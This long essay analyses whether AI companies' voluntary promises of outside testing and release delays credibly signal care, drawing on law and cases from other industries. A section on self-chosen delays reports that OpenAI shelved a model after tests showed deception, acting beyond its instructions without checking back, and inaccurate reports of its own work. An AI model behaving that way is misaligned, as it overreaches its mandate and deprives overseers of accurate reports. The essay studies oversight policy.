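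People close to Anthropic disagree about whether its policy was ever binding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider defended the change by pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But the insider accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replied in the post's LessWrong discussion that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

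The insider is right about the text, but the rule never bound Anthropic, because Anthropic could rewrite it. Anthropic's board must approve changes, in consultation with the Trust, but the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A six-month notice period would make it much harder to waive a rule just because a competitor was about to launch.

### How long testers have had

A firm promise to wait for a report means little if the testers don't have enough time to find problems. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a minimum testing period, and some recent testers have had only days. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short because companies give access voluntarily.

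Harder tests also cost money. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that one test he was asked to build would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A tester with two weeks and a small budget will probably rely on older tests, and many models already score too highly on those for the results to mean much.

If a rushed test finds only a third of the serious problems that a full one would, the promise costs a careless company just 5 + 0.2 × 200 = 45, so every company makes it, even if every bad result delays the release. Giving the evaluator power to block a release would not change this, because it can't object to a problem it had no time to find. A company could address this by promising a minimum testing period and postponing the launch if it delivers the model late.

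The release of GPT-6 Astra shows that a company can take more time for testing when it wants to. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out, based on its internal evaluations, that the model had critical hacking abilities, and that it would expand safety testing. OpenAI first released the model almost four weeks later.

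### Delays the companies chose themselves

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope of its task and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

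The decision was costly for OpenAI. Jackson notes that it came the day before the company's annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He expects some people to dismiss the announcement as a way to make the technology sound powerful, but he thinks OpenAI would have noticed that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. If OpenAI had only wanted publicity, it could have found a way to get it that put less business at risk.

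The decision does not show that an outsider's finding would have had the same effect. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the concerns arose in internal testing, and Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". Managers may trust their own staff more than an outside evaluator, and an internal finding lets them choose how and when to announce it. The public is also more likely to hear about a model a company shelves than one it launches despite a bad internal result. This single case shows that OpenAI sometimes acts on such results, but not whether it does so often enough to clear the threshold of 0.79 in the worked example.

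OpenAI had already slowed down in August, after the Hugging Face incident and its own finding about GPT-6 Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It said the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

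In November, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the six weeks as a delay to the public release. It also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new models until it improved the filters that catch misuse. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

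Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is consistent with a costly delay, because a careful company in the worked example also comes out ahead, gaining more in reputation than it loses by waiting. The announcement's value as evidence of care depends on whether a careless company could have made it and gained as much. A delay of about six weeks that doesn't depend on a test result would cost careful and careless companies similar amounts, so it is weaker evidence of care than a delay that lasts until an outside tester is satisfied.

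### Harm before release

If some of the worst risks arise before release, as Apollo Research argues, delaying only the release would not prevent them. Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", and the Hugging Face incident supports his claim. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

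This objection is strongest for models that act against their developers' wishes. It is weaker for misuse. A model that could help someone build a weapon becomes much more dangerous when millions of people can use it, so delaying its release still offers protection.

A promise to delay release is also a weaker signal if the company can still use the model internally. Suppose a company holds a model back from customers but uses it to write code and design its successor, and so recovers half of the 200 it would otherwise lose from the delay. The promise then costs a careless company 65 rather than 125, and some careless companies will make it. A promise that also covered internal use would cost them more to imitate.

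The companies have begun to add earlier checks. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait before it uses new frontier models to help build their successors. Amodei suggested that a law might require 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

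Outsiders will find delays to training and internal use harder to check, because neither has a public launch date. Under Anthropic's policy, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed, and staff may be using the model in the meantime. An embedded evaluator could confirm when internal use began and whether the company had waited as long as it promised.

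## What it costs to break the promise

A company that has promised to hold back a dangerous model has a selfish reason to keep its word only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the loss from the delay, which is 200 in the worked example. If a breach might go unnoticed, the penalty has to be higher. It has to exceed 400 if outsiders notice half of all breaches, and 1,000 if they notice one in five. Critics have accused AI companies of several breaches since 2023, but nobody has shown that any of them hurt a company nearly as much as a delay would.

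### Did companies promise Britain early access?

In June 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted it was unclear what the companies had pledged to share. At the Bletchley Park AI summit that November, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to test new models before release (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). UKTN (2023) reported it was unclear whether the agreement was binding.

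The following spring, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, used its newsletter to accuse OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of failing to share their models with the British institute before deployment. It said only Google DeepMind had done so. Meta's Nick Clegg argued that companies could not go through separate tests in every country.

Others objected that nobody had published a written promise for the companies to break. The closest thing to one is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the Bletchley session. It records that the governments and companies present recognized the importance of collaborating on tests and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. The statement says that outside tests should take place before and after deployment, but it leaves each government to ensure this for models developed in its own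 country. That gave Britain little claim on OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, which are American, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

AISI itself did not complain in public. Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024) reported in February that AISI had begun testing advanced systems before deployment. A few months later, AISI wrote that it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies.

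The companies knew how Sunak had described the agreement and could have corrected him, but they were still negotiating with his government and had a reason to keep quiet. Their silence let them take credit for a promise that nobody could prove they had broken, so they faced almost no penalty for breaking it.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had made written promises about safety reports in both the White House and Seoul commitments. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google called the report "forthcoming" and had not answered when asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model.

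According to TIME, Google published a short document on the model 22 days after releasing it and added detailed test results on April 28. The update mentioned outside testers but did not name them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of a "failure to honour" its commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, adds that they wanted a set timetable for future reports, with the names of outside testers and the dates of their tests.

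Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks", including by AISI. It told TIME that the testers included AISI, Apollo Research and two other firms, but that AISI had received the model only after its release. In April, a Google executive had said that the report was missing because the release was "experimental", and that one would follow at the full launch.

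That explanation is weak, because Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. But neither set of commitments gave a deadline for the reports, so Google could argue that a late one still counted. It had less of an excuse for taking five months to name any outside testers, because it had promised at Seoul to explain how outsiders took part in assessing its risks.

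A customer who wanted to punish Google for its late report had few better alternatives, because other companies were doing much the same. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after launch, and published none for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider that model to be at the frontier. xAI had released Grok 4 in July and still had not published a report on it when the letter appeared.

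### How the White House signatories scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

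Wang and colleagues found enough evidence of outside testing for eight companies: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their testing covered all the risks the commitments listed. They were also the only two with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the American institute test their models.

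The other eight companies did not necessarily break their word. A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had not promised to publish evidence on most of these points. The original commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and a smaller signatory such as Inflection may never have built one. The scoring also has at least one inconsistency. Wang and colleagues found "no relevant evidence" of external red-teaming at Amazon, but noted under another question that Amazon had reported using it.

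The grades also cannot show whether the promise changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that followed averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fit the commitments better. Still, scores ranged from 13 to 83 percent among companies that had made essentially the same promise, so outsiders could learn little from a signature alone.

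### What the companies lost

No company paid a fine in any of these cases, because the commitments did not provide for fines. Google received several weeks of critical coverage and a letter from legislators. Neither the letter nor the reports about it mentioned a customer who had left, an investor who had sold shares or a researcher who had resigned.

Google may still have lost something, since a customer who quietly chose a competitor would not have made the news. Researchers could measure any loss by comparing Google's contracts or accepted job offers before and after the episode with those of a similar company that had published on time. But so many companies were late that year that researchers would struggle to find one.

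The dispute over early access does not seem to have done lasting damage to the companies' relations with Britain. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. Because AISI depends on companies for access, it has little reason to punish them for past lapses.

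A clearer loss of staff followed OpenAI's broken promise about computing power. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 after long disagreements over the company's priorities, and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He soon joined Anthropic. His team knew about the shortage because it experienced it directly. Few employees would know whether an outside tester had received the access it was promised, so they are less likely to punish that kind of breach.

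In the worked example, a penalty below about 158 would not deter even a careless company from making the promise. A few weeks of bad publicity is probably a much smaller penalty than that for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

### False claims to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. After the White House announcement, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* that the FTC could enforce the new pledges, although words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies leeway. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a claim, omission or practice is legally deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material,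 meaning that it matters to customers' decisions.

The FTC would have an easy case against a company that falsely told customers METR had tested a model. It would have a harder case against a company that sincerely promised a test in January and dropped the plan in June, because it would have to show that the promise had misled people. The agency also needs a definite statement to base its case on. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that, given what AI companies have told their users, the FTC may have no viable case against them under a policy it proposed in July 2026.

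The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and violating the order can bring penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. An AI company that broke a testing promise might therefore face a large penalty only if it later violated an order.

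The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, notes that the news came out one day after technology leaders at the White House signed a self-regulatory accord that set no penalties. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency subpoenaed both companies in mid-October over potential consumer protection violations.

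*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that demands for testimony followed on October 26. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models.

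The FTC has not publicly accused OpenAI or Anthropic of breaking a promise about outside testing. But with a company's marketing and internal records, it could compare what the company told customers with what it did. The FTC also planned to request information from METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). That request could reveal breaches that a confidentiality agreement would otherwise hide. It could also make companies more careful about what they show evaluators, if they expect the government to ask for it later.

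Politics may weaken the deterrent. Anthropic predicted in its stock market filing that it would keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company appears to confirm this. A company that expects an investigation whether or not it keeps its word has less reason to keep it. But the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the FTC's recent approach as limiting legal theories that might impede AI while preserving its power to act against deceptive claims. If so, a plainly false claim about testing would remain risky even under an administration that otherwise wanted to regulate AI lightly.

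### False claims to investors

Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. When a company does this, its investors can sue it over false statements. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought shares in the offering can recover losses from an important falsehood or omission in the document the company filed for the sale, without proving that it meant to mislead them. For other statements, such as a blog post, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires investors to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that this caused their loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also seek penalties.

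Anthropic's S-1 filing covers some of its safety promises. After a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will go ahead with embedded evaluators but will take the other steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry does. A false statement about the evaluators would be riskier for Anthropic in the filing than in one of Amodei's essays.

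Shareholders are poor enforcers of a safety promise, however, because they can recover money only if they have lost it. If a company skips a test it promised and releases a model early, its share price may well rise, and shareholders will have nothing to sue over until something goes wrong. The SEC's case against Boeing also came after a disaster. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, over assurances that its 737 MAX was safe. It had given those assurances after one of the planes crashed, when it knew of a problem with the flight controls.

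Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague assurances. In 2017, a federal appeals court ruled that Hewlett-Packard had not misled shareholders by promoting its code of ethics, even though its chief executive had broken the code, because the code expressed aspirations. A court would probably treat "We are committed to rigorous outside testing" the same way, but it might allow a claim over a specific promise such as "METR will test this model for four weeks before release."

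A company can also protect itself with warnings. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages describe risks, including that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Investors who buy shares after reading that can hardly claim they weren't warned. Federal law also shields many forecasts that come with such warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering. Anthropic's statements to investors about its plans may therefore carry less legal risk after the offering than those in the filing.

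Google's parent company has had public shareholders since 2004, so securities law already applied to it when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the safety report still came out late.

### State laws that hold companies to their own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making a voluntary promise binding. Its main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

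Under SB 53, a company that includes outside testing in its framework breaks the law if it skips that testing, even though the law does not require companies to include it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow the framework or for making materially false statements about following it. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which makes a hidden breach more likely to come out. The company can still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any important change within 30 days and gives its reasons.

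A $1 million fine will not make a large company delay a model. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, so the maximum fine for one violation would be less than 0.001% of that. The attorney general's finding might matter more than the fine, because customers could cite it when choosing a supplier and shareholders could use it in a lawsuit.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. Companies must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have allowed up to $10 million and $30 million.

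| Law | What it punishes | Who can act | What the company can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | claims likely to mislead consumers | FTC | usually an order first, then more than $50,000 per violation of the order |
| Securities laws | false statements that matter to investors | shareholders and the SEC | the shareholders' losses, plus penalties |
| California's SB 53 | breaking its own framework; false statements about catastrophic risk | state attorney general | up to $1 million per violation |
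| New York's RAISE Act | missing reports; false statements | state attorney general | up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The federal government may try to override some state AI laws. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains the FTC's theory that a company may be deceiving its users if it alters its model's answers to comply with a state law, and that the state law would be no defense. Arnold & Porter warns that this could create uncertainty for companies with their own responsible-AI commitments. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that state AI laws generally do not make it impossible to obey the FTC Act, which is what this kind of override requires. The theory is also a weak threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because a company can publish a framework without changing any of its model's answers.

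### Why liability can make promises vaguer

All four of these laws punish companies for what they say, so a company can reduce its risk by saying less. Even a careful company may do this if the law punishes honest failures. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it will miss a testing deadline through no fault of its own, for instance because the evaluator runs short of staff. If the penalty is 300, the expected penalty is 60. Subtracting that and the original cost of 25 from the 100 it gains in reputation leaves 15. If companies that promise only to "work with outside experts" are valued at the average of 50, the careful company does better by making the same vague promise.

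With a penalty of 100 for an honest failure, the same company would keep 55 and make the specific promise. A law can therefore deter careless companies without discouraging careful ones from making specific promises if it punishes deliberate breaches heavily and honest failures lightly. SB 53 partly does this by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith, but the exemption doesn't protect a company that fails to follow its own framework.

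Companies have begun to separate commitments a court could enforce from voluntary ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The company can now set higher aims in the voluntary policy without making each one a legal duty, but readers have to check which document a promise appears in. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to both.

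Anthropic was also more guarded in its filing than Amodei was in his essays. Mowshowitz thinks the company tried to sound as normal as possible and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason, although a company selling shares has other reasons not to dwell on such sacrifices.

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state a precise goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. A precise promise is easier for outsiders to check, but also easier to sue over. AI Lab Watch suggests that companies explain their plans for various situations and distinguish these from binding commitments. A company could then say what it expects to do without guaranteeing it, though outsiders should give it less credit for a plan than for a guarantee.

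### When the law requires the testing

Legislators can avoid this problem by requiring outside assessment whether or not a company has promised it. Illinois has done so in SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require such audits. A company cannot escape the audits by promising less, but it could give the auditors less to check by publishing a vague framework.

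The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce the most serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for these risks. They may skip this if a model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be acceptable, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator despite their best efforts. They must send any available evaluator reports to the EU's AI Office and justify any decision not to use an evaluator. The public may see only a summary.

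Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times the maximum for one violation in California. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A signatory that skipped outside testing would not automatically be fined, but it would lose its simplest way of showing that it had complied with the Act.

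A legal duty on every company, like the one Amodei proposed, removes the signal but can still improve how companies behave. In the worked example, a careless company avoids an expected cost of 125 by not making the promise. If the law required both the test and the delay, the company would face that cost. It would then take precautions that cut its chance of a serious problem from 60 to 10 percent if they cost less than the 100 they would save in expected delays. More companies would therefore be careful, though no promise would show the public which ones were careful.

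Companies could still stand out by doing more than the law requires. A signatory to the European code could have outsiders test even the models that qualify for an exception, let those testers publish their findings, and agree not to release a model until the testers were satisfied.

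## What similar promises did in other industries

AI companies have been promising outside testing only since 2023, and there are too few of them to determine statistically whether the careful ones promise more. Other industries have longer records. Researchers have studied chemical makers, factories, private companies and health insurers, comparing those that chose some form of outside scrutiny with those that did not.

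### A pledge that nobody checked

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989, the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to adopt.

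The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much, and a plan to save office paper might have qualified. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association. One board member of the association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

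King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered about 1,500 companies with 3,606 facilities, all of which had to report toxic chemical releases to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

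Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Dirty companies had an extra reason to join, because membership gave them some protection against critics and lawsuits. Suppose joining costs any company 30, and is worth 20 to a clean company and 50 to a dirty one. Only the dirty company joins, so an observer who takes membership as a sign of care would mistake the dirty company for the careful one.

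Members did not clean up faster, either. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by less than 2. In King and Lenox's main comparison, members improved more slowly relative to their peers. That difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company with itself over time, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. The evidence that the program failed to speed up members' improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

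Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. And emissions do not measure whether members got better at preventing accidents. But the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could honestly advertise progress that companies outside the program had also made.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, drew on later studies of Responsible Care and still counted the entry of bad firms and shirking by members among the main obstacles to such programs. By then the program was changing. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to his research by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. King writes in Tuck School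 of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. Showing whether the outside checks worked would require a comparison like the first one for the years after the change.

Nuclear power is a more encouraging example of an industry policing itself. American operators belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. The institute twice passed its assessment to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents and called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". The institute also had fewer companies to watch than the chemical association did, and regulation limited competition between those companies.

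### A certificate from an outside auditor

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its effects on the environment. Like Responsible Care, it does not set limits on pollution. However, to get a certificate, a facility needs an outside auditor to confirm that its management system meets the standard.

Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied nearly 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and concluded that certified facilities complied with the law better than they would have without certification. Their companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords*, covered more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others, even though the standard's monitoring and sanctions were weak.

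Well-run facilities might have been more likely to seek certificates. Potoski and Prakash tried to rule this out by controlling for each facility's past record and adjusting statistically for its decision to join. This possibility matters to a government that wants to know whether certification reduces pollution, but less to a customer who only wants to identify the cleaner facility, because the certificate is informative either way.

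Other researchers, including King, Lenox and a colleague, are less optimistic about environmental management systems. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* lists their study along with others on both sides. It also notes that the vast majority of facilities that adopt all or part of such a system never have an outsider certify it. A company's statement that it has a management system is therefore much weaker evidence than a certificate.

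Differences between countries may explain some of the disagreement. At the end of 1999, Western Europe had 52 percent of the world's 14,106 certified facilities and the United States had 4.5 percent. American companies were wary of certification because it could expose their records to public scrutiny. That risk would have deterred facilities with something to hide, so an American certificate may have been a better signal than a European one.

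### What choosing or dropping an audit revealed

British law requires larger companies to have their accounts audited. In 2004, the government raised the turnover threshold for private companies from £1 million to £5.6 million. Many companies that had always needed an audit could now choose whether to have one.

An audit makes a company's accounts more reliable, and an optional audit also shows that the company was willing to undergo it. In *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (2011), Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman separated these two effects by studying companies that were audited both before and after audits became optional. The companies' credit ratings rose after the change, although their accounts were no more reliable than before and the only new information was that they had chosen to be audited.

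The ratings of companies that dropped their audits fell. That result is harder to interpret, because these companies had both become less transparent and revealed that they did not want an audit. Ratings also reflect only what the raters believed. To test whether the raters were right, a researcher would have to check whether the companies that dropped their audits later defaulted more often.

Even so, this is the best evidence from any of these industries that an optional check can produce a separating outcome. It also supports the argument that legally requiring every company to have the check removes the signal, since lenders could not tell which companies would have chosen an audit while audits were compulsory.

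Companies had reason to expect the penalty. After the threshold reached £10.2 million, the credit agency Graydon warned in Accountancy Age's *Unaudited accounts risk credit rating and wider economy* (2016) that companies that gave up their audits risked their access to finance and suppliers. Raters assessed companies individually and could easily spot one that had given up its audit, because the law had required an audit the year before. An AI company that let METR examine one model but not the next would be in a similar position only if someone with money at stake kept track.

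### Health plans that stayed silent

American health maintenance organizations, or HMOs, are insurers that generally cover only care from doctors in their own network. In the early 1990s they had a reputation for poor service, and patients could not easily judge the quality of care. A nonprofit, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, began accrediting them in 1991. Applying was voluntary, but the committee published every result, including denials.

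*Competition and disclosure incentives* (Jin 2005) reports that only 36 percent of the plans had applied for review by the end of 1998. Nearly all would have applied if staying silent had hurt them enough. The plans that applied covered 69 percent of HMO patients, but larger plans were more likely to apply in the first place, so this figure does not show that patients avoided the others. An application cost $10,000, and preparing for the review cost another $20,000 to $90,000, which may have kept some good small plans from applying.

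Jin compared 3,020 counties over eight years to see whether competition affected disclosure. In counties with more HMOs, the first application for accreditation came earlier, and at least one plan was more likely to apply. But a smaller share of the plans applied, and it was less likely that all of them did. Jin's explanation is that plans used accreditation to distinguish themselves from competitors. Once one plan has won the customers who care most about quality, another may do better by saving the expense and competing on something else. Jin cautions that the results show a correlation and do not establish that competition caused plans not to disclose.

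The committee also collected scores for measures such as cancer screening and child immunization, and each plan could decide every year whether to have them released publicly. According to PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for national health insurance, as many as half of the participating plans stopped disclosing their scores in 1998 and 1999. Researchers at Harvard and Public Citizen found that low-quality plans were more than three times as likely to stop as the best ones. A patient would usually have been right to take it as a bad sign when a plan stopped disclosing its scores.

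In the studies Jin reviews, patients responded to accreditation and to overall ratings, such as a news magazine's stars, but not to the detailed scores. *Incentives for voluntary disclosure of quality information in HMO markets* (2010) found that unraveling led many plans to disclose but stopped before all of them had, and that plans in markets with high-risk patients disclosed less. An insurer known for excellent diabetes care would attract diabetics, who are expensive to insure, so even a good plan could have a reason not to disclose its quality.

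Restaurants in Los Angeles County came much closer to the theory. Jin summarizes her earlier work with Phillip Leslie on the hygiene grade cards that the county gave to restaurants it had inspected. Some cities required restaurants to display the card, and others left the choice to the owner. Hygiene improved substantially in both groups of cities, and the difference between them was too small to matter economically. Diners probably knew that an inspected restaurant had a card, so they could suspect a bad grade if it wasn't displayed, whereas an HMO that had never applied had no result to hide.

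### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat set up the country's first system of private environmental audits. Factories hired and paid their own auditors, and the state's pollution board came to think the reports were unreliable. In 2009 it asked researchers for help.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the board in Gujarat's two largest cities and published the results in 2013. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the researchers chose factories at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common pool, checked their work, and gave them a bonus for accurate reports.

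Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new one, they were 80 percent less likely to submit a false reading. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 28 percent, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

An 80 percent drop in false reports could make a promise of outside testing informative. In the worked example, the promise costs a careless company only 65 if its evaluator conceals half of the serious problems. If the evaluator instead concealed one in ten, an 80 percent drop, the cost would rise to 5 + 0.54 × 200 = 113. That is more than the company gains from the promise, so it would not make one.

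The factories in the new system were chosen at random, so this experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the other studies. But the researchers made several changes at once, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from assigning auditors at random and how much from the pay or the checks. The experiment shows that honest auditing changes what factories do, but because the audits were compulsory, it doesn't show that careful factories would have volunteered for them.

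The pollution board approved a reform in 2012 that included random assignment of auditors, a fixed fee and checks by academic experts, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the research. The changes took another three years to take effect. Software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Factories still pay for their audits, but they cannot use the money to get a lenient one. For AI companies, this suggests that who controls the payment may matter more than where it comes from. Anthropic could keep funding its evaluators through a pool as long as somebody else chose them.

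### Comparing the designs

| Program | Outside check | Sanction | Publication | Who pays for the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | none | expulsion, never used | self-assessment goes to the association | no check to pay for | dirtier firms joined and improved no faster |
| ISO 14001 | certifying auditor | weak | the certificate | the facility | certified American facilities cut emissions more; other studies disagree |
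| Optional British audits | accountant | worse credit rating | audited accounts | the company | ratings rose for companies that kept audits and fell for those that dropped them |
| HMO accreditation | review team | no penalty for not applying | every result, including denials | the plan | 36 percent of plans applied |
| Gujarat's experimental audits | randomly assigned auditor | the regulator's penalties | report goes to the regulator | a common pool | far fewer false reports and 28 percent less pollution |

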